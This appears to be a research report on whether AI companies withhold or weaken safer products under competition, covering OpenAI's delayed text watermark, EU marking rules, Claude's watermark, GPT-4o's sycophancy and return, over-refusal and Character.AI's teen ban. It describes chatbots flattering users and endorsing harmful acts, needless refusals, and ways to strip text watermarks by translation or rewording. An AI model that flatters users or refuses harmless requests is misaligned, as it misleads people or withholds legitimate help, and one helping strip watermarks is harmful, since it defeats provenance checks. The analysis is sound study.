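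The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This supports the idea that developers may drop a precaution because a competitor has done so, although it doesn't prove that the opponent's choice was the cause.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory.

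They interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but the rules could explain it more simply. The loser could not suffer a setback, so a player who was behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up. A real developer in second place can still be sued when its chatbot harms someone. The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it can show how people behave within a race but not whether they would have been more careful alone.

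### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game. In the two-player version, people chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. Among seven models, the share ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 was at 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano at 54 per cent. Most models repeated a few patterns of play, whereas people used every pattern the researchers identified.

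The effect of falling behind was also inconsistent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. When the researchers told it that its company was run by someone fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often overall, and more often in the lead than in last place. Adding players did not steadily increase or decrease Unsafe play.

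The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not include this one and may do better. Still, Pham and colleagues warn against treating a plausible series of moves as evidence of strategy, and their results are a weak basis for predicting what the managers of an AI company would do.

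### Why a finished product is different

Safety work takes time, which can set a company back in a race, but a developer that has finished a safer version has already spent that time. For example, turning on OpenAI's finished text watermark would hardly have delayed the company's next model. Fear of losing users therefore explains leaving it off much better than fear of losing a race.

Race models are more useful for explaining why a developer might never build a safer version. A company in a hurry may skip the experiments that would have produced a better filter. Skipping them could do more harm than withholding, but it fails the first part of the three-part test for withholding because no safer version is ready. Strong pressure to be first could even make withholding less common, because companies would have fewer safer versions to withhold.

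The two problems overlap when a finished safeguard slows later work. Chips that run filters can't train the next model, and a model that has lost some of its reasoning ability is less useful to the developer's own engineers. A developer might reasonably have worried about the chips when the overhead was 23.7 per cent, but that worry is much less plausible at roughly 1 per cent.

In the Chicago model, a firm that slows down gives its rivals less reason to hurry. But a firm that releases a safeguard its users dislike gives rivals a reason to omit theirs, because they can attract the users it loses. A credible promise to keep the safeguard might make this worse, since rivals would know the opportunity would last. Promises could still help if each developer wanted to release its safer version and was only waiting for the others.

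An experiment on withholding safer products would have to give each player two finished products, one safer and one more popular, and let customers move between players. It would also need some players without a rival, to show how many sell the more popular product even without competition.

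## Text watermarking in ChatGPT and Claude

By late 2023 OpenAI had two versions of ChatGPT, one with a text watermark and one without. It had asked users whether they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and it released no text watermark until late 2026. This is the closest AI case to Liggett's. Its second phase began in 2026, when a European law required OpenAI and its rivals to mark their text at about the same time.

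### How a secret key marks a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, then picks one using a random number. After "today the weather is", for example, "warm" and "cool" may both be likely. To watermark the text, the software computes that number from a secret key and the last few words instead of generating it in the ordinary way. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and test whether the words match them more often than they would by chance.

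*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple text watermark. Before each token, the software picks a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens on it somewhat more likely. If the list always covers half the vocabulary, someone who writes 200 tokens without knowing the lists will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. The odds of using 130 by chance are below 1 in 50,000.

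The method needs places where the model could have chosen different words. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model has almost no choice, so the answer carries almost no signal. Code has the same problem, although the comments in it leave more freedom, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026).

Green lists slightly distort the model's choice of words. Later methods avoid this by arranging the keyed numbers so that each word keeps its original probability on average. Information Age reports that Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID, which picks words by a kind of tournament among the candidates.

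### Whether a watermark is a safety feature

Text watermarking is meant to address the risk that readers mistake AI text for a person's work, such as a student's essay, a fake review or a flood of anonymous articles. OpenAI files its work on marking AI content under "Safety". But a watermark doesn't make a chatbot's answers safer. If ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, the advice is just as dangerous with a watermark, so some people would call watermarking a transparency feature rather than a safety feature.

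A watermark also reduces the hazard only if somebody can run the detector. When OpenAI announced its watermark in October 2026, it offered the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic had no public detector in August, though it planned to offer one. The watermark does little for teachers and publishers until they can check a text. According to Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, it will probably be more useful to large platforms and researchers, who can measure how much AI text is circulating or trace a campaign that posts thousands of unedited texts.

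A watermark can also harm honest users. If someone writes a report and asks a chatbot to polish it, the polished version may carry the mark. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, adds that only the company with the key can test for the mark, so a writer cannot independently challenge the result.

A watermarked ChatGPT counts as a safety-improved model if the watermark makes undisclosed AI text somewhat less common. But the improvement is much less certain than with a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon.

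### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI says in a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI (2024) that it hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarks. In January 2023 it released a classifier, a program that estimates from the style of a text whether an AI wrote it. It shut the classifier down that July because it was often wrong. A watermark should be more accurate, because the detector checks for a pattern that the developer put in the text.

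The Wall Street Journal revealed the finished watermark in August 2024, citing internal documents that described it as 99.9 per cent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the passages were and how often the detector flagged human writing. OpenAI was vaguer in a public blog post, summarised by TechSpot, which called the method highly accurate and effective against local changes such as paraphrasing.

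The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's report on two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. This was probably the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in the case study. In the other, a survey of ChatGPT users, 69 per cent thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

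Some accounts of that result leave out the part about a rival, without which the survey would not be evidence about competition. TechSpot, for example, reports that 30 per cent would use the chatbot less if OpenAI introduced watermarks, and considers this the likely main reason for the delay.

OpenAI gave other reasons after the Journal's report appeared. It said users could remove the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. A spokesperson said the company was taking a "deliberate approach" because of the complexities and the likely effect on the "broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI".

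OpenAI also worried that even a detector that is rarely wrong would falsely accuse many people if it were widely used. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 human-written essays and universities check 10 million of them, it will flag 10,000. OpenAI was exploring signed metadata instead, a kind of certificate attached to the content that produces no false positives. But its work on this for text had only begun, and it has since acknowledged that metadata on images is easily lost.

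These are serious reasons, and most of them, certainly the concern about foreign-language writers, would apply even if ChatGPT had no competitors. Easy removal is a less convincing reason for withholding the watermark entirely, since many students who paste an answer into an essay would not bother to translate it into another language and back.

Competitors affect how useful the watermark is. Willison argues that a determined cheat can use another company's model, so a watermark on ChatGPT alone is ineffective and bad for business. If he is right, watermarking by rivals would have helped OpenAI lose fewer users and detect more undisclosed AI text. Cheats could still have used open-weight models to avoid a watermark.

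### The first phase and the three-part test

There is good evidence for the first part of the test, that a safer version was ready. OpenAI confirmed that it had developed the method, and its employees were arguing about whether to release it, which they would be unlikely to do over a rough prototype. However, the watermark that OpenAI eventually released is a new one. The old one may have had faults that the leaks did not mention, or the researchers may have found something better in the meantime.

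The second part is simple for this period, because ChatGPT users got no text watermark at all.

The user survey is the best evidence on the third part, whether OpenAI would have released the watermark if its rivals had done the same. OpenAI thought its rivals' behaviour important enough to include in the survey question. But the published result has no comparison figure for how many people would have used ChatGPT less if every chatbot had a watermark. A student who uses ChatGPT to cheat might stop using chatbots altogether if all of them could expose him.

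If most of the nearly 30 per cent would have cut back even if every competitor had a watermark too, OpenAI would have had almost as much reason to withhold its own in that case. It is also easy to say in a survey that you would use a product less, and few people cancel a service as readily as they say they will.

Competition therefore probably contributed to OpenAI's decision. Nothing public shows that it was decisive, and no leaked document shows that OpenAI made the release conditional on what Google or Anthropic did.

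### Article 50 and the 2026 rollouts

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, but not minor editing help such as correcting spelling.

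The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, but this extension covered only the marking duty (ComplianceHub, 2026). A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The first draft, from December 2025, called for combining several kinds of marking, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The European Commission published the final code in summer 2026, and companies that sign and follow it are presumed to be obeying the law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. The law leaves the choice of watermark to each company.

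In August, Anthropic began watermarking text worldwide from Claude models launched on or after the 2nd of that month. The watermark covers the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Users cannot opt out. On 2 December, Anthropic was still preparing the watermark for its older models, according to Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*.

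OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own system, textGrain. It said it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex over the coming weeks, on every subscription plan but only in the EU. The watermark is off by default for API customers, but those anywhere can turn it on for some models, as ETV Bharat reports in *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026).

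OpenAI seems to have started marking text before the December deadline. Clubic, citing Le Monde, dates the start to November, while Gameblog's *L'Europe impose mercredi deux règles aux IA comme ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) puts it in October. Neither account confirms that all eligible users are covered, and outsiders cannot easily check while OpenAI controls access to the detector.

Google's practice is less clear. In August, Information Age wrote that Google already watermarked most of its AI-generated text. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had built SynthID into the systems that run its Gemini chatbot and published the text watermark for others to use. But in late November, Világgazdaság's *Vége lehet az AI-tartalmak vadnyugati korszakának* (2026) still described the text watermark as coming soon to Gemini. None of these reports specifies which countries or products "most" covers.

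### What textGrain can detect

With textGrain, OpenAI tries to limit how much the watermark constrains the model. In some earlier methods, the key fully determines the next word, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. textGrain leaves part of the choice to chance.

In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), the software sorts the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to generate random scores for them. It then makes groups with high scores more likely to be chosen. Each word must keep its original probability on average, and the watermark may use no more than a fixed share β of the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next word is. At β = 0 there is no watermark. A larger β makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces the variety between answers.

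The detector recomputes the score behind each token, converts it into a number *Y* between 0 and 1, and adds up

−log(1 − *Y*)

over the whole passage. In text without the watermark, every value of *Y* is equally likely, and each token adds 1 on average. A human passage of 400 tokens therefore scores about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. To flag only 1 human passage in 100, the detector needs a threshold of about 448, or 1.12 per token. With 200 tokens the threshold rises to about 1.17 per token, because chance matters more in a short text.

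OpenAI's published results fit this pattern. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, its detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). It did much worse on mathematics. Lupa.cz reports detection rates of 42 to 69 per cent for other European languages.

Editing quickly weakens the signal. In another of OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent cut it to 17 per cent. One changed word can spoil the signal at several positions because the keyed numbers depend on the words before them, a textGrain report co-author tells Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*.

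If a teacher could use this detector on 100 essays of about 300 words, 20 of them copied straight from ChatGPT, at the 95 per cent rate it would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about one of the others. If all 20 students replaced a quarter of the words, it would catch only three or four. The real numbers would vary with the subject of the essays.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that heavy editing hurts textGrain more than two earlier kinds of watermark. Let *n* be the number of tokens, and suppose that the watermark survives at a share *n*^(−*p*) of positions and that the model has a chance of *n*^(−*q*) of choosing something other than its likeliest token. In the basic version of textGrain, a detector can succeed on very long texts only if

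*p* + *q* < 1/2,

whereas the older methods need only 2*p* + *q* < 1.

For a text of 10,000 tokens and a *q* of 0.2, the model chooses a token other than the most likely one about 16 per cent of the time. The watermark must then survive at roughly 6 per cent of positions with textGrain, compared with 2.5 per cent with the older methods. These percentages are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as texts become ever longer. OpenAI reports that textGrain did at least as well in its tests as the other methods, including SynthID for text, so the theoretical disadvantage may matter little for an ordinary essay.

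OpenAI also says that in its tests the watermark did not affect how capable or fast its models are, or how their answers read. If so, fear of worse answers is a poor explanation for leaving it off elsewhere.

It is uncertain whether these detection rates satisfy the law. Desmarais points out that there is no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work. A regulator could decide that textGrain is as robust as current technology allows, or that a watermark that often disappears after light editing is not good enough.

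### Did Anthropic lose users?

For about two months, Claude marked its text worldwide while ChatGPT did not, which was a rough test of the fear behind OpenAI's survey. Exame's *Claude enfrenta onda de cancelamentos após criar marca invisível em textos* (2026) recounts Business Insider's interviews with four people who said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions. They worried that clients or universities would find a mark on work that Claude had only corrected or translated. One of them, who had paid at least $100 a month, was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to xAI's Grok, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026).

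Dozens of others posted on X that they had cancelled too. According to Mynavi News, BetaNews likewise counted at least four paying users at first and then dozens of posts. These may be largely the same people. Most of the cancellations are unconfirmed, and a screenshot of one does not show whether the person later resubscribed.

Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations (Shah, 2026, *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*). The company has an interest in saying so, and it first said it within days of the announcement, before firms on long contracts would have had time to leave. Cancellation figures also exclude users who keep their subscriptions but ask Claude fewer questions.

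Still, the known losses are tiny. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, so 100 cancellations would be one in 3,000, not counting private subscribers. If anything like 30 per cent of users had sharply reduced their use, Anthropic would probably have struggled to hide it for long. The two groups are not quite comparable, since OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in 2023, when students may have made up a larger share of its users than programmers do of Anthropic's. But the episode suggests that OpenAI's survey overstated how much a watermark would reduce use.

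### Why ChatGPT's text is still unmarked elsewhere

Since the EU rollout, OpenAI has withheld the watermark only in part, from ordinary ChatGPT users in the rest of the world.

OpenAI does not object in principle to marking AI content outside Europe. It puts SynthID watermarks on the images and audio its tools generate, without a regional limit, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). There is a technical reason to treat text differently, because image watermarks can survive resizing and screenshots better than text watermarks survive editing. There may also be a commercial reason, since people probably mind less if others learn that ChatGPT made a picture than if they learn that it wrote a job application.

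The regional difference shows that the law was enough to make OpenAI watermark ChatGPT's text. But the law applies to every company, so we can't infer much about OpenAI's motives from its compliance.

OpenAI's behavior outside the EU is more informative. If OpenAI had only been waiting for its largest competitors, it should by now have been willing to turn on textGrain worldwide, as Anthropic did with its own watermark. It has not, which counts against the third part of the test. However, OpenAI may be waiting for others, such as xAI or the Chinese developers, or it may extend the watermark after a trial period in Europe.

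Anthropic's decision may even have given OpenAI more reason to leave its own text unmarked, since it could win users who dislike Claude's watermark. In that case OpenAI would be withholding its watermark for competitive reasons, but seeing competitors adopt watermarks would not persuade it to add one.

The API option lets customers outside Europe turn on the watermark. This helps a publisher that wants to prove where its text came from, but a company that sells fake reviews will leave the option off.

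## Safer chatbots that users liked less

OpenAI withheld its text watermark for years, but in August 2025 it released GPT-5, a chatbot that flattered people less. Many users preferred the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI's concessions to them may count as dilution, the weakening of a safer version after its release.

GPT-4o's best-known fault was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's good intentions and blamed the park. Sycophancy about litter does little harm, but a chatbot may be just as encouraging to someone who wants to stop taking their medicine.

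### What agreeable answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Forum users had blamed the writer in every case, but on average the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. The study also tested the models on statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among the answers that clearly took a position, 47 per cent endorsed the act.

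They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel that most people would blame them for, and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them.

After these live conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" (about one point on a seven-point scale) and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about half a point). The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Yet participants in the live experiment rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality and rated their likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher.

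The 13 per cent is a difference in average ratings, so it doesn't mean that 13 per cent more users would return. Participants had no rival chatbot to switch to. The researchers compared only support with criticism, so they could not tell whether a tactful, balanced answer would have pleased people as much as flattery. Still, a company choosing between these two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the more harmful one.

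One of the experiments also varied the chatbot's tone, giving some participants warm, human-sounding answers and others neutral ones. Tone made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour or whether they wanted to return. So a developer can probably make a chatbot friendlier without making it more sycophantic, which matters for judging what OpenAI later did to GPT-5.

### How user ratings reward flattery

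Developers use ratings to train models as well as to choose between them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes answers to a prompt and the company scores them on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Whether an honest or a flattering answer scores higher depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 90 on the company's main signal and 60 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 80 and 75. If user feedback counts for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 81 to 78.5. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 77.5 to 75, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

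Average ratings also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people. Even if the new version harmed all of them, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them might still rate it highly.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

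*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI decided to release the update. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that when OpenAI tested these on some of its users, people preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

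OpenAI agrees on the main point, saying that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but that it launched the model because trial users liked it. It also says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI admits that its release process had no test for sycophancy, whereas Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the Times.

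The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything, including one user's joke proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe". On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

Users complained in public about a GPT‑4o update that trial users had preferred. The two groups may have been different kinds of people, or flattery may be pleasant in one conversation and irritating after a week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Withdrawing the update would both please users and reduce the hazard, and OpenAI did so within days.

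The late-March version that OpenAI restored only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI called it more balanced, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

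OpenAI therefore had an older, probably less flattering version and chose not to use it. This comes close to withholding a safer model, but the older version was also worse at other tasks, and no published document says that OpenAI would have restored it if Google or Anthropic had done something similar.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It changed course within days, as Willison (2025) records in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it in their menu again. The removal did not affect other companies' products that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

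Users missed more than the flattery. One Reddit user whom Willison quotes relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play and "emotional nuance", and found that GPT-5 handled these differently. Willison also cites Casey Fiesler, a professor, who says a more careful chatbot may be better for people who ask it for advice about their lives, but that suddenly taking the old one away could also hurt them.

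On 15 August OpenAI began making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the company said users would notice small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The experiment on tone makes the claim about sycophancy plausible, but OpenAI did not publish the test results with the announcement.

In September OpenAI added a safeguard to the restored GPT-4o. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject, ChatGPT could pass that message to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. After strong reactions from GPT-4o's users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in a statement that Willison reproduced. Users could keep GPT-4o for most purposes, but it did not always answer in the conversations where it was most dangerous.

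OpenAI announced the routing plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, about a week after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company over their son's suicide. The lawsuit may have sped up the work, but OpenAI said it was already under way.

### How much safer GPT-5 was

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating different models' answers.

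OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its update to ChatGPT reduced answers falling short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the subject, compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. Clinicians also compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the updated model gave 39 per cent fewer undesired answers about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42 per cent fewer where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and 52 per cent fewer about suicide and self-harm. These figures are approximate because pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of their ratings.

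They also provide little evidence about the August GPT-5, the version users first protested against. In an automated test on more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the October version followed OpenAI's guidelines 92 per cent of the time and the previous GPT-5 only 27 per cent. The clinicians' figure implies that the October model would give about 61 undesired answers in such conversations for every 100 from GPT-4o. If that were a 65 per cent cut from the August GPT-5, the August model would have given about 174, many more than GPT-4o.

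This calculation is not valid as it stands, because the 65 per cent comes from ordinary traffic, while the clinicians rated conversations chosen for their difficulty. But it shows that OpenAI's figures cannot establish that the August model was safer than GPT-4o for people in a crisis.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5 was safer in some respects. The Times describes the model, released in August, as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also saw a significant improvement in simulated crises, but were less satisfied with its answers to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

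### The October announcement

That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. According to the Times, he also said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

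This is the strongest evidence in the episode that competition mattered, but the reporters quoted only the words about competitive pressure. They paraphrased the statement about the safer version, and "safer" may be their description rather than Turley's. If he wrote only that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, he may have been thinking of its dull style. The Times report doesn't mention any instruction in the message or the memo to remove a safeguard.

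The reporters conclude more broadly that OpenAI is looking for a setting that attracts more users without destabilising some of them, which is a reasonable inference from the sequence of events. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. A high return rate can mean that, but participants in the Stanford experiments also wanted to return to the chatbot that gave them worse advice.

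In mid-October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again because OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The order of events partly supports him, since the update for people in distress came first. ChatGPT now let users choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality means that people who want blunt answers don't have to put up with a chatty model. But the people most likely to be harmed by an agreeable chatbot may also be the most likely to choose one. Whether offering the choice weakens protection depends on whether it changes only the model's tone or also how readily it agrees.

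### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. It also said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

The 0.1 per cent probably understates how attached GPT-4o's users were. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the company counted all users, most of them could not have chosen it. If 1 user in 20 had access, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose it. That would still be a small group, but it was a committed one, and some of its members tried to build their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT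 users are building DIY versions*.

They could do this partly because OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API. GPT-5.1 also stayed in the API after leaving ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside researchers can therefore give these models the same sycophancy test to see whether the later, warmer ones agree with users more. The results would be only a rough guide to ChatGPT itself, because the app adds its own instructions and sends some messages to other models.

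### Refusing harmless requests

Users also complain about models that refuse too much, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a chatbot might not explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". Such refusals protect nobody, so a developer that corrects them has improved the product, provided that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

When a chatbot starts refusing fewer requests, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it has lost protection or only makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a model refuses 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The developer then relaxes it, so that it refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Refusals fall from about 50,900 to 10,900, and users are happier, but the number of dangerous requests that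 the model answers doubles from 50 to 100. Outsiders need the refusal rates for both kinds of request, before and after the change, to see whether it reduced protection.

Anthropic's second set of jailbreak filters was close to purely a correction of errors, because it flagged far fewer ordinary requests than the first and the company's researchers found the new approach harder to bypass.

OpenAI's case is less clear. In its notice about GPT-4o's retirement, the company promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", but did not say how often either occurred. An unnecessary refusal is a mistake by definition, but a response that one user finds preachy may be a useful warning to another, such as someone with an eating disorder who asks about fasting for ten days.

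A developer can sometimes avoid the choice between refusing and complying. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells ChatGPT that they would rather talk to an AI than to real people. The updated model thanks the user and says it is glad they enjoy the conversation, then encourages them to spend time with other people, without endorsing the idea that chatbots can replace friends.

OpenAI also wants to relax its rules for adults only. It was working on an adult version of ChatGPT and had introduced software in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. Teenagers would keep the existing restrictions unless the software mistook them for adults.

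### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities, accepted a much larger drop in use. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company limited teenagers to two hours a day until the ban started on 25 November.

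Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, called Character.AI's new age policy one of the most restrictive among chatbot platforms. At least some competitors therefore still offered teenagers the kind of chats Character.AI was about to withdraw. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, did not wait for competitors to follow but said he hoped the decision "raises the bar for everybody else", according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

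The company had strong reasons of its own for the ban. It faced several lawsuits from families and growing pressure from lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Both raise *L*, the loss that the company avoids, in the condition for releasing a safer product alone. A firm that expects jury trials over teenagers' deaths may be willing to give up its teenage users, even if all of them move to a competitor.

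The case contradicts the claim that no AI company will restrict its product before its rivals do, but it is weaker evidence about companies that face less legal pressure. Character.AI had already tightened its rules on sexual conversations with minors in October 2024, on the same day that the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. Both steps look more like responses to legal and political pressure than attempts to compete on safety.

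The ban may also have protected fewer teenagers than it seems. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages. Teenagers who couldn't get past the check could use a less restricted chatbot elsewhere. If they did, the company would have reduced its own legal risk more than the danger to them. Measuring either effect would require figures on how many teenagers left and where they went.

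Losing the chatbot could also be dangerous. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when Character.AI's ban began, and asked the state to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI phased in the ban over about four weeks. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025. When it removed the model again, it gave the remaining users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". A company can have a good safety reason to temporarily bring back a product that people depend on, even if the product is worse for them.

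### Did rivals cause the dilution?

OpenAI released GPT-5 rather than withholding it, so the three-part test needs a small change. The revised test is met if a safer version was ready, the developer weakened it after release, and the developer did so because competitors had not followed.

The October version of GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. The August version was probably less sycophantic, but it is less clear that it was safer for people in a crisis. The return of GPT-4o is the clearest example of OpenAI backing away from a safer model. For six months, paying customers could again choose GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just replaced with a less flattering model, although the safeguard for sensitive messages removed some of the danger after September. OpenAI also made the default model friendlier, but nobody has shown that it became more sycophantic, and its answers to people in distress improved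 a great deal over the same period.

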